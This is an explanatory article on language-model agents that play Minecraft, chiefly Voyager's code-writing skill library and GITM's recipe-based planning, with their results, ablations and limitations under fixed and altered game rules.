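# Language-model agents in Minecraft: how they build skill libraries, and what happens when the game's rules differ

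## Minecraft as a test for agents, and what it means for its rules to be fixed

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world of cubes, collect materials and turn them into tools, buildings and other objects. It has no score or storyline, and every new world has its own landscape. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to test agents, which are programs that observe an environment and choose actions over many steps to reach a goal. Since 2023, many of these agents have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model receives a description of the situation and writes an action, a plan or a short program. The agent carries it out, returns the result to the model, and keeps what worked in a skill library, a store of programs or plans for later tasks. Two influential systems from 2023 are Voyager, which writes programs, and GITM, which plans using a supplied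 stock of recipes and wiki pages. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GITM.

Their designers built and tested both in the ordinary game, where three planks and two sticks always make a wooden pickaxe in every world. An agent can do very well there without showing that it can discover a rule for itself, because its language model may have already learned the rule from its training text. Several later experiments therefore changed the rules.

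### From a log to a diamond

Minecraft's official beginners' guide, *I Want to Craft Stuff!*, describes the basic loop as breaking a block, picking it up and placing it somewhere else. A new player starts by punching a tree, which drops wood. The player then crafts by placing items in a small grid, and if they match a recipe, the game replaces them with a product. A recipe is the rule for which items, and how many of each, make another item. Every player carries a grid of four squares, which is enough to make planks, sticks and a crafting table. The crafting table opens a grid of nine squares, which larger recipes such as a pickaxe require. Smelting is a separate process in which a furnace burns fuel to turn one item into another, such as iron ore into an iron ingot.

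Many blocks yield nothing unless the player mines them with a good enough tool. Researchers call what an object lets an agent do with it an affordance, and affordances depend on what the agent is holding. A player can get iron from iron ore with a stone pickaxe, but not with a wooden one. According to the Minecraft Wiki, any pickaxe works on stone, but gold and diamond ore need an iron pickaxe or better.

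These requirements form a technology tree, which orders the game's items by what a player must obtain first. The shortest ordinary route to a diamond involves twelve items.

| Item obtained | Action | Used up | Needed but kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | mine | nothing | nothing |
| 4 planks | craft | 1 log | nothing |
| 4 sticks | craft | 2 planks | nothing |
| Crafting table | craft | 4 planks | nothing |
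| Wooden pickaxe | craft | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | mine | nothing | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | craft | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | craft | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Iron ore | mine | nothing | stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | smelt | 1 iron ore, fuel | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | craft | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
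| Diamond | mine | nothing | iron pickaxe |

For planning, it helps to write the technology tree as a dependency graph, with an edge from each required item to the item it helps obtain. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, write each edge as a triple (u, q, v): an agent needs q units of item u to obtain item v. The early part of the route then looks like this, with q on the arrow:

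```
log            --1-->  planks (4 per log)
planks         --4-->  crafting table
planks         --2-->  sticks (4 at a time)
planks         --3-->  wooden pickaxe
sticks         --2-->  wooden pickaxe
crafting table --1-->  wooden pickaxe
wooden pickaxe --1-->  cobblestone
cobblestone    --3-->  stone pickaxe
sticks         --2-->  stone pickaxe
crafting table --1-->  stone pickaxe
stone pickaxe  --1-->  iron ore
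```

An agent plans by working backward from its goal through each item's requirements until it reaches items that require nothing, adding up the quantities on the way. For a diamond, the three pickaxes need six sticks in total. Sticks come in fours, so the agent crafts two batches from four planks. The wooden pickaxe takes three more planks and the crafting table four, for a total of eleven planks, which take three logs. The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take eleven cobblestone. Finally, the agent needs three iron ore for the iron pickaxe and some fuel to smelt them.

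One wrong edge in an agent's graph can ruin a long plan. If the graph shows that a wooden pickaxe can mine iron ore, the agent will fail at the ore and at everything that needs iron, including the diamond. The full graph is much larger than the route to the diamond. Zhu and colleagues counted 262 obtainable items in the Overworld, the game's main region, after leaving out those that come only from trading, treasure chests and a few other special sources. Lee and colleagues assume that the graph has no loops. This simplifies the game slightly, because a player can, for example, smelt an iron pickaxe back into an iron nugget.

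### Keyboard, named actions or code

An agent can play Minecraft through the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave their agent this interface at twenty actions per second, so it had to craft items by opening a menu and dragging materials into the right squares. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent that presses the attack button at random on half of its steps has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of completing them, or about one in a billion billion. Proficient human players needed a median of 970 actions to make a crafting table and 2,790 to make stone tools. Most of the environments in MineRL, a standard research package, have a similar interface. The agent typically receives only the screen image, according to MineRL's *General Information*.

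Designers can instead give the agent a fixed list of named actions, each standing for many key presses. GITM has nine, including `explore`, `approach` and `craft`, and hand-written scripts carry them out. Lee and colleagues have their planner choose only among mine, craft and smelt. With such a list, the model does not have to learn how to walk to a tree or where a stick goes in the crafting grid, but it cannot do anything the list leaves out.

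Code is more flexible. The language model writes a program that calls control primitives, which are hand-written functions such as "mine this block". The program can combine them with loops and conditions, for instance to collect logs until the inventory holds three and then craft planks. Voyager builds its skill library by saving programs under names so that later programs can call them.

The interface determines how many of the game's rules the agent has to know. If a function called `craft` looks up the ingredients, the agent can make a pickaxe without knowing the recipe, so its success is partly due to whoever wrote the function.

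### MineDojo and Mineflayer

GITM runs on MineDojo, a research platform that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built on top of the game and MineRL's code. MineDojo comes with 3,141 tasks, and a program can score roughly half of them. Its controls are between a keyboard and a list of named actions. The agent moves step by step, but it can craft or smelt an item with a single action, `craft`, which takes the desired item as its argument.

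MineDojo also supplies data that the screen does not show. The agent can read its inventory as a list of names and quantities, along with its exact coordinates and the type of terrain it stands on. MineDojo's *Observation Space* also includes the names and properties of the 27 blocks in a 3×3×3 cube around the agent, including blocks behind it. Researchers can enlarge that cube or switch on simulated lidar, which sends out rays from the agent and returns the name, distance and position of whatever they hit, as well as the level of tool a block requires. MineDojo's *Privileged Observation* restricts the larger cubes and the lidar "in favor of fairness", but allows them for purposes such as scripting a tree-chopping bot. GITM uses both the larger cubes and lidar instead of the screen image, but it uses the block data only for navigation, so that the agent cannot look through rock for ore.

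MineDojo's *Action Space* describes a mask, a list of yes-or-no values marking which items the agent could craft or smelt from its current inventory. An agent with access to the mask can see a recipe's effect without having learned the recipe.

Voyager runs on Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. Mineflayer's functions cover movement, digging, crafting and fighting, and a bot can find any block in its surroundings, including buried ore, within milliseconds. The library also comes with tables, documented in PrismarineJS's *API*, that list all blocks, items and recipes, and how well each tool works on each material. A program loads these tables by version number, so they contain the published rules of that version and would be wrong about any recipe that a server's owner had changed.

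### What reinforcement learning had achieved by early 2023

Before language models, most Minecraft agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward for some outcomes, and adjusts itself to earn more. The standard goal was to obtain diamonds, which was also the goal of competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. This is hard to learn because an untrained agent acting at random almost never earns a reward. Baker and colleagues trained an agent from scratch using keyboard and mouse controls, and it never learned to collect logs reliably.

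To address this, they first had the agent imitate people. They trained a model on recordings of hired players to infer key presses from video, applied it to about 70,000 hours of online footage, and trained the agent to copy the inferred key presses. After further imitation and then reinforcement learning, the agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time collected diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%. Pretraining alone took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

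In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3 without human examples. The agent learned a predictive model of the game and practised inside it. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one processor for nine days, although the setup made blocks easier to break. Finding a diamond at some point in training is a much weaker result than finding one reliably. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, DreamerV3 succeeded in 0.01% of episodes.

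Zhu and colleagues drew two arguments for language models from this record. The first is that training fixes the goal in the agent's parameters, so an agent that has learned to find diamonds cannot easily take on a different item. The second is that a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover by trial what anyone can read in a wiki, such as the depth at which diamonds are common. Both points are fair, but success rates also depend on the interface each agent uses. Hafner and colleagues observe that Voyager gets about as far in the technology tree as DreamerV3, but uses high-level actions engineered specifically for Minecraft. Reinforcement learning has also advanced since then. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent that obtained diamonds with mouse and keyboard after learning only from recorded play, without practising in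 the game.

### Three sources of knowledge

A language-model agent can learn in three ways that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe. Its model's training data may have included the fact, which makes it prior knowledge. Its designers may give it a document containing the fact, as in GITM. Or the agent may learn from experience, by trying a wooden pickaxe on the ore, getting nothing, and later succeeding with a stone one.

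None of the three is fully dependable. A model's recall has gaps, even though the public web holds an enormous amount about Minecraft (Fan and colleagues collected 6,735 wiki pages and more than 340,000 Reddit posts). When Lee and colleagues had a small model (7 billion parameters) write out a dependency graph, it missed requirements and included items that don't exist in the game. Documents have errors too. MineDojo's page on lidar states that mining diamond ore requires a diamond pickaxe, which itself takes three diamonds to make. An iron pickaxe is enough, as an answer in wikiHow's *Make a Pickaxe on Minecraft* confirms. Experience can mislead when an action fails for an unrelated reason, such as a script getting stuck in deep water.

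In the ordinary game the three sources mostly agree, so it is hard to tell from a success which one an agent relied on. If an agent crafts a pickaxe on its first attempt and saves the program, the skill is correct whether the agent worked out the recipe or remembered it. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by removing the tasks in which game knowledge matters most. A language model screened 3,382 Minecraft tasks and rejected more than half for depending on rules peculiar to the game, leaving 1,497. The remaining tasks were still hard. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of single-step tasks but 24% of those with unstated prerequisites. Another remedy is to change the rules, which keeps recipes in the test but makes the remembered versions wrong.

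### Fixed, altered and changing rules

Each new Minecraft world has randomly generated terrain, so an agent cannot memorise where the iron is and has to search for it. But the recipes and affordances are the same in every world, and the terrain follows the same general patterns. In the version that GITM plays, for example, diamonds are most common around levels 10 to 12, and cactus grows only in certain regions. An agent whose saved programs still work in a new world has therefore handled unfamiliar terrain under unchanged rules.

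Calling Minecraft's rules fixed means both that they stay constant while the agent plays and that they match the descriptions in its language model's training data. An experiment can change the game so that either of these is no longer true.

Altered rules differ from those of the ordinary game but stay constant throughout a run. Suppose a furnace requires eight planks instead of eight cobblestone. The agent will probably try cobblestone because of its prior knowledge, and it must then give up a belief that thousands of web pages support. Once it has found the plank recipe and saved a program for it, the program keeps working. Researchers have altered the rules of both Minecraft and Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional survival game modelled on it.

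Rules count as changing if they are altered during the agent's lifetime, after it has stored skills. For example, an agent might make furnaces from cobblestone for hours, save the program, and build other programs on top of it before the recipe switches to planks. The saved program was correct when the agent tested it, but now it fails, and so does every program that calls it. The agent has to notice that its evidence is out of date and distinguish this from an everyday failure, such as a shortage of materials.

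Good results with altered rules are weak evidence that an agent can handle rules that keep changing. An agent that always trusts its first success over its prior knowledge will learn the plank furnace recipe quickly, but it will keep trying to use it after the rules change again.

Minecraft's own rules are fixed only within a version. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a test release in early February 2020 let players make a netherite pickaxe, the strongest kind, at a crafting table. About four weeks later, another test release moved the recipe to a different workbench, the smithing table, and a 2023 release added another ingredient. An agent that had saved the first recipe and kept playing through those updates would have seen the rules change twice without an experimenter changing them.

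## Voyager: writing, testing and storing skills as code

Voyager, the agent presented in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), plays Minecraft with only the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. It chooses its own tasks, writes a program for each one, and saves the programs that work. OpenAI's GPT-4 does most of this, and the model's parameters don't change, so whatever the agent learns while playing goes into its skill library or its record of completed and failed tasks.

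The whole system is a loop:

```
repeat:
    GPT-4 proposes a task
    up to 4 times, until the task succeeds:
        find the 5 most relevant programs in the library
        GPT-4 writes or revises a program
        run the program; collect game messages and errors
        GPT-4 judges the result and criticises failures
    if the task succeeded: save the program
    record the task as completed or failed
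```

GPT-4 has a separate prompt for each of its three jobs. Wang and colleagues call the judging step "self-verification" and repeatedly running and revising a program "iterative prompting". One of their example programs makes a stone shovel from one cobblestone and two sticks.

### Proposing the task

Voyager's automatic curriculum uses GPT-4 to propose tasks. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's state, including its inventory, equipment, position and health, and the names of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. It also receives lists of completed and failed tasks. It reasons about the agent's progress and names one task in a short phrase, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

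Wang and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to propose a new task that the agent can manage with its current resources and skills. An agent that has a wooden pickaxe and some cobblestone is ready for a stone shovel, but not for a diamond sword. The task should also suit the surroundings, so in a desert it makes sense to learn to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

The description starts short and grows as the agent completes tasks. Nearby creatures appear in it after five tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. From then on, the prompt also includes questions and answers about the game. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes questions that suit the situation, such as how to obtain diamond ore, and then answers them. It can use wiki pages for this, but Wang and colleagues call the wiki optional because GPT-3.5 already understands Minecraft well.

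The order in which Voyager advances through the technology tree thus depends a lot on GPT-4's prior knowledge. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover tools, gives the example of rotten flesh. To obtain it, an agent must find a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill one. GPT-4 already knows that zombies drop it, so Voyager only has to find a zombie and kill it.

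### Retrieving skills and writing the program

Before GPT-4 writes any code, the system searches the library for programs that might help. GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for how to do the task. An embedding model then turns the suggestion, along with any recent game messages, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. The library contains such a list for every saved program, and the system picks the five programs whose lists are closest to the new one. For a stone shovel, these might include programs for collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

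GPT-4 receives these five programs together with the task, the agent's state and a list of control primitives for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting, placing blocks, fighting and using chests. It explains why any previous attempt failed, plans the steps, and then writes a JavaScript function.

The instructions ask for functions that later programs can reuse. A function should check the agent's inventory for the materials it needs and collect any that are missing, because the agent may be carrying different items next time.

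The primitives handle many details. `killMob` carries out an entire fight with a creature and picks up what it drops. `craftItem` walks to a nearby crafting table, looks up the recipe through Mineflayer and makes the item, but GPT-4's program has to gather the ingredients before calling it.

### Revising a program that fails

In the shovel example, the program fails because the agent has no sticks and too few planks to make any. Wang and colleagues wrote the primitives so that they post messages about such problems in the game's chat. Here the messages state that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks, and two more sticks to make the shovel. Both go into GPT-4's next prompt, along with the failed program. GPT-4 then adds the missing steps, which in outline are:

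```
if the agent has fewer than 2 sticks:
    if it has fewer than 2 acacia planks:
        mine 1 acacia log
        craft planks from it
    craft sticks
craft the stone shovel
```

These messages are unusually helpful because they list the missing ingredients and the exact quantities, so GPT-4 can repair the program even if it can't reproduce the whole recipe on its own. If the messages reported only that crafting had failed, GPT-4 would have to work out whether the problem was the ingredients, the quantities or the lack of a crafting table.

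Errors from the JavaScript interpreter are another kind of feedback. In a second example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe. Minecraft has acacia wood, but an axe made from acacia planks is just a wooden axe. `craftItem` stopped with an error message that no item had that name, and the interpreter gave the line number. GPT-4 changed the name to "wooden axe" and kept the ingredients, which were already correct.

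### Judging the result

A program can run without an error and still fail its task, for example by collecting two logs instead of three or by stopping when it can't find water. Hand-written checks would require a new test for every task the curriculum generates. Voyager instead makes another call to GPT-4, giving it the task and the agent's state after the program has run, but not the program itself. GPT-4 reasons about whether the agent has met the requirement, answers yes or no, and suggests what to do differently if the answer is no.

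Wang and colleagues put several worked examples in the prompt. In one, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory contains a crafting table, six planks and four sticks. The agent has enough materials but no pickaxe, so the correct answer is that the task is not complete, with advice to combine three planks and two sticks at the table. In another, the task is to mine five iron ore, and the agent has five raw iron, which counts as a success because mining the ore yields raw iron. Examples like these show GPT-4 how to answer and also give it some knowledge of the game.

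A check based only on the final state can pass an agent that did nothing. One example treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and another treats a full hunger bar as proof that it ate. But the agent may already have had the flesh, or never been hungry. Some tasks leave no trace in the inventory, and the text gives only limited information about the surroundings. Wang and colleagues therefore instruct the model that proposes tasks to avoid building tasks and others that have to be checked on the screen, such as placing four torches.

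If GPT-4 rejects the result, Voyager adds the criticism to the next prompt for writing code. After four unsuccessful rounds, it records the task as failed and gets another from the curriculum. The curriculum can propose the failed task again later, when the agent has more skills or better equipment.

### Storing a program, and what its test covers

Once GPT-4 accepts the shovel, Voyager adds the program to its library. GPT-3.5 describes what the program does in at most six sentences, and the embedding model turns the description into numbers for later searches. A published program for smelting iron calls another saved program, `craftFurnace`, if the agent has no furnace. This lets GPT-4 write a long procedure as a short program, because earlier programs already contain most of the steps.

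Acceptance means that the program worked once, starting from one particular inventory. `craftWoodenPlanks`, another of the published skills, shows how little this can cover. In outline, it does the following:

```
wood = a type of log in the inventory, if there is one
if there is none: mine a log
craft planks of type "wood"
```

This works if the agent is already carrying a log. If it is not, the program mines one but never updates `wood`. The variable is still empty when the last line runs, so the program requests planks without a type and fails. GPT-4 wrote the second line to handle an empty inventory, but a test that starts with a log in the inventory does not cover that case.

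Other published skills follow the instructions to varying degrees. The skill for catching fish first checks for a fishing rod and makes one if necessary, but the skill for filling a bucket with water does not check for a bucket. Several are also less general than instructed, with a fixed quantity in both the name and the code, such as `smeltFiveRawIron`. *GATE* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Voyager has no mechanism for removing duplicates, so near-identical programs can accumulate. Each program also has a fixed list of ingredients to collect, so it works only as long as the recipe stays the same.

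### Exploration and the technology tree

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 prompting iterations each. An iteration is one round of writing and running code, so a difficult task can take four. Conditions were somewhat easier than in ordinary play. If the agent died, it came back nearby with its inventory intact, and it automatically picked up its crafting table and furnace after each program.

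In the three runs, the agent collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of about 63. In one run it made fishing rods, beds and a full set of iron armour, and in another it collected diamonds and made a diamond sword.

No available language-model agent could play Minecraft without modification, so the team adapted three agents designed for text tasks as comparisons. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and actions. Reflexion adds written reflection on past failures. AutoGPT divides a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. All three used GPT-4 and were given the general task of exploring and collecting as many items as possible. ReAct found at most four items in a run and Reflexion five. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 in three runs, but Voyager found 3.3 times as many on average. The journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), lowers this figure to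 3.1.

The team also counted how many iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material. Fractions show how many of the three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | 0/3 |
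| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The paper's best-known claim, that Voyager reaches milestones up to 15.3 times faster, comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 iterations in the first column by Voyager's 6. The advantage is smaller for harder tools, at 8.5 times for stone (94 ÷ 11) and 6.4 times for iron (135 ÷ 21).

The exact ratio deserves little weight because AutoGPT's results vary widely between runs and conflict with other parts of the paper. The list of items from its first run contains no tools, but the table shows all three runs making wooden, stone and iron ones. The standard deviation is also impossible. Three runs of at most 160 iterations, with an average of 135, could have a standard deviation of at most about 43, not the reported 103. The team may have let some AutoGPT runs continue past 160 iterations for this measurement, but the paper does not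 mention it.

The table also shows that the skill library contributed little to the headline figure. Without it, Voyager needed 7 iterations instead of 6 to make a wooden tool, and slightly fewer to make a stone one. The library seems to help more with iron and diamond tools, which take more steps, although only one run made a diamond tool.

Two later groups ran Voyager again and got slower results. Luo and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own skill library, report an average of 48 iterations for an iron tool instead of 21, though two of their three runs reached diamond tools. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and measured 11 iterations for a wooden pickaxe, 19 for stone and 25 for iron. One of their three runs failed to make an iron pickaxe within the limit of 30 iterations. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the original prompts may suit GPT-4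 better than GPT-4o. With only three runs in each experiment, some of the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Buried ore and the 32-block search

`mineBlock` makes these milestones easier to reach than they would be for a person. It uses Mineflayer to find blocks up to 32 blocks away, including buried ones, and then goes to them. Wang and colleagues tell GPT-4 to keep its own searches within the same distance, adding "Do not cheat," but this limit still allows it to find a diamond behind ten blocks of solid rock.

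*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of access helps. Current language models wrote programs for a Minecraft agent under two conditions. In one, the tools could use all the terrain the game had loaded around the agent, as Mineflayer's can. In the other, they could use only what the agent had seen or touched. Each model played 50 one-hour games per condition. Three mid-sized models obtained diamonds in 76% to 94% of games with full access, but in only 32% to 40% without it. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, obtained them in 72% of games without it.

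The team tested one model with the full-access tools limited to Voyager's range of 32 blocks, and this made almost no difference. Removing only the line-of-sight requirement closed more than 90% of the gap for two models. The advantage evidently comes from being able to see through rock, even over a short distance.

These experiments used a different agent from Voyager, one without an automatic curriculum or a growing skill library. The results are still relevant to interpreting Voyager's diamond run, because finding a diamond is one of the hardest parts of getting one, and Voyager uses a hand-written function for the last part of the search.

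### Four new tasks in a new world

To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. None of these four products appears among the items obtained in the three exploration runs. GPT-4 first divided each task into smaller goals, which replaced the automatic curriculum. Every agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations.

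| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | 0/3 | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

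Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts. Without its library, it still succeeded in eleven, so the library mainly saved time. It cut the iterations needed from 36 to 19 for the diamond pickaxe, but only from 27 to 21 for the lava bucket, where the ranges overlap. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in four of twelve with Voyager's library, which is better evidence that the saved programs are useful in themselves.

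These new tasks consisted mostly of familiar steps. A diamond pickaxe requires wooden, stone and iron pickaxes first, and a compass requires iron. The agent could reuse its old programs for those steps because the recipes had stayed the same and the programs searched for materials in the new terrain.

According to the instructions that accompany the code for MineDojo's *Voyager*, the division into smaller goals is occasionally illogical, and users should repeat it if the goals look flawed.

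### What happens without each component

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of the system, one at a time, and counted the items that the agent found. Choosing tasks at random had the largest effect. When each task was to obtain an item picked at random from 101 that Voyager had obtained, the agent found 93% fewer items, or about four instead of 63. A random task can easily require a diamond sword when the agent has no wood, and four rounds of revising the code don't solve that problem.

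A fixed list of tasks written by a person also did worse than the automatic curriculum. That comparison is less informative because the list had only ten tasks and led straight to a diamond, so an agent following it was likely to collect fewer different items than one told to explore.

The results for Reflexion also suggest that the curriculum matters more than the feedback. Like Voyager, Reflexion received game messages, interpreter errors and self-verification, but it had no curriculum or library and found five items per run. Voyager without the library still made iron tools every time. The biggest difference between Reflexion and this version of Voyager seems to be the curriculum, for which GPT-4 used information about Minecraft from its training to generate a series of specific, achievable tasks.

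Self-verification was the most important kind of feedback. Without it, the number of items fell by 73%, partly because the system could not detect when a task was complete. It used four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, which limited it to 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The 73% drop therefore combines the effects of missing criticism and wasted rounds, and the experiment does not separate them. Removing the game messages or the interpreter errors also reduced the number of items, but by less.

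Without the skill library, the agent kept up at first and then levelled off. This fits the results for tools, where the library made little difference until iron tools. Early tasks are short enough for GPT-4 to write the code from the primitives alone, but later ones involve many steps that it would have to write again each time without the library.

Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, with GPT-4 choosing the tasks and judging the results in both cases. A later version of GPT-4, from June 2023, performed about as well as the original. The method needs a model that can program well, because with a weaker one, the same loop mostly produces failed attempts.

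### Cost, wrong judgments and invented items

GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time, and Wang and colleagues list this first among Voyager's limitations. They used GPT-3.5 for simpler jobs, such as describing programs and answering questions about the game.

The agent also gets stuck on some tasks despite the feedback, and self-verification makes mistakes. In one case, GPT-4 did not recognise string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A mistake like this wastes time because the agent has to repeat a task it has already done. Accepting a failed attempt as a success would be worse, because the faulty program would go into the library and later programs might call it. The paper does not report how often either error occurs.

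GPT-4 also makes things up. The curriculum sometimes included tasks to obtain a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the version of the game Voyager played. Some programs called functions that were not among the primitives. GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone as fuel for smelting, although it does not burn in Minecraft.

Iterative prompting corrects some of these mistakes more easily than others. If a program calls a missing function, the interpreter reports the exact line, and GPT-4 can correct it in the next round. If the task is impossible, no program can succeed, and the agent may use all four rounds before moving on. The fuel mistake comes from a wrong belief about the game, and correcting one program doesn't change GPT-4's parameters. It can make the same mistake the next time it writes a smelting program, unless the prompt includes an earlier program that used coal.

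### Adding sight: VoyagerVision

The original Voyager could not see the game, because the version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues accepted only text. The agent knew the names of nearby blocks but not what the scene looked like, a serious handicap for building, which depends on how blocks are arranged. The team showed that people could help by looking at a structure and criticising it, or by dividing the work into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a rectangular obsidian frame that leads to another region of the game.

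VoyagerVision replaces the human observer with screenshots. Smyth and Suglia placed a virtual camera at the agent's head and gave the image to GPT-4o whenever it proposed a task, wrote a program or judged a result. They also rewrote the prompts so that the curriculum, which had discouraged building, encourages it and has the agent collect 16 blocks of dirt beforehand for scaffolding. After finishing a structure, the agent is supposed to move to a spot with a good view of it, so that the next screenshot is useful for judging.

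The researchers first tested five structures, with five attempts at each in a flat world and five in a normal one. GPT-4o judged every result, and then the researchers themselves checked the structures.

| Structure | Accepted by GPT-4o | Correct on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Nether portal | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
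| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Two of the twenty accepted structures were wrong, both of them pyramids. This gives a rough idea of how often self-verification accepts a failure, which the original paper does not provide. However, the sample is small, and judging a pyramid from a screenshot is different from checking an inventory for a shovel.

The agent built 12 correct structures on flat ground and 6 in normal worlds. On uneven terrain it often failed to find a suitable place to build, and it kept making the same mistake after GPT-4o had criticised it. It built stairs more successfully than a plain wall, perhaps because the prompt described stairs as three adjacent pillars of different heights but gave no such explanation of the wall.

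In a second test, the agent chose its own building projects for 50 iterations and also had to gather the materials. Over twelve runs, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures, and 39% of its building attempts succeeded. Most of the structures were about as simple as those in the first test. Smyth and Suglia describe the original Voyager as incapable of building. This fits what it did without human help, but it had also been instructed not to try.

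Screenshots did not help with gathering resources. With them, the agent needed 9 iterations for a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 27 for an iron one, about the same as GPT-4o without them. This is probably because the inventory already shows whether the agent has a pickaxe, and `mineBlock` finds the ore without a picture.

Vision also did not help much with the harder structures, because GPT-4o writes the program for a whole structure at once and receives an image of the result only after the program has finished. If the second row of a wall is misplaced, GPT-4o cannot detect this until the agent has built the remaining rows on top. Smyth and Suglia propose taking screenshots during construction and dividing large structures into steps, so that the agent can correct a mistake before continuing.

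## Ghost in the Minecraft: planning from recipes and a wiki

GITM gets its facts about Minecraft from documents, while Voyager gets most of its facts from GPT-4's training. Zhu and colleagues assembled a knowledge base of crafting recipes, smelting recipes and Minecraft Wiki pages, and a language model uses it to look up what each item requires. The model is GPT-3.5, which Voyager uses only for simpler jobs, and its parameters don't change while the agent plays.

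Ghost in the Minecraft (GITM) argues that earlier agents struggled because they had to map a distant goal, such as a diamond, directly to key presses. GITM splits this into three stages. A decomposer breaks the goal into sub-goals, a planner turns each sub-goal into a list of named actions, and an interface turns each action into keyboard and mouse operations. GPT-3.5 does the decomposing and planning. The paper calls the last stage the "LLM Interface", but it consists of hand-written scripts.

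```
decomposer: build a tree of sub-goals
for each sub-goal, prerequisites first:
    planner: write a list of actions
    interface: carry out the actions in order
        if one fails: report it; the planner revises the list
    if the sub-goal succeeded: store the action list
```

### From a goal to a tree of sub-goals

The decomposer writes every goal in a format with five fields. For a wooden pickaxe, they look like this:

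```
object:    wooden pickaxe
count:     1
material:  3 planks, 2 sticks
tool:      crafting table
info:      craft it from 3 planks and 2 sticks
           at a crafting table
```

To fill in the fields, the system first searches the knowledge base for text about the object, using an embedding model to compare meanings, as Voyager does when it looks for programs. GPT-3.5 then extracts the materials, the tool and any useful advice. It is prompted to work from the retrieved text and not just from its own knowledge. The `info` field adds little for a pickaxe but matters for items the agent has to find. For a diamond, it can include the depth at which diamonds are common, which is not part of any recipe.

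Each material and tool then becomes a goal of its own, and the system looks up its requirements in the same way:

```
wooden pickaxe (1)
|-- planks (3)
|     `-- log (1)
|-- sticks (2)
|     `-- planks (2)
|           `-- log (1)
`-- crafting table (1)
      `-- planks (4)
            `-- log (1)
```

The agent works through the tree in post-order, obtaining everything below an item before the item itself. It collects logs and makes planks before it makes sticks and a crafting table, and it makes the pickaxe last. The tree requires nine planks in total, and therefore three logs.

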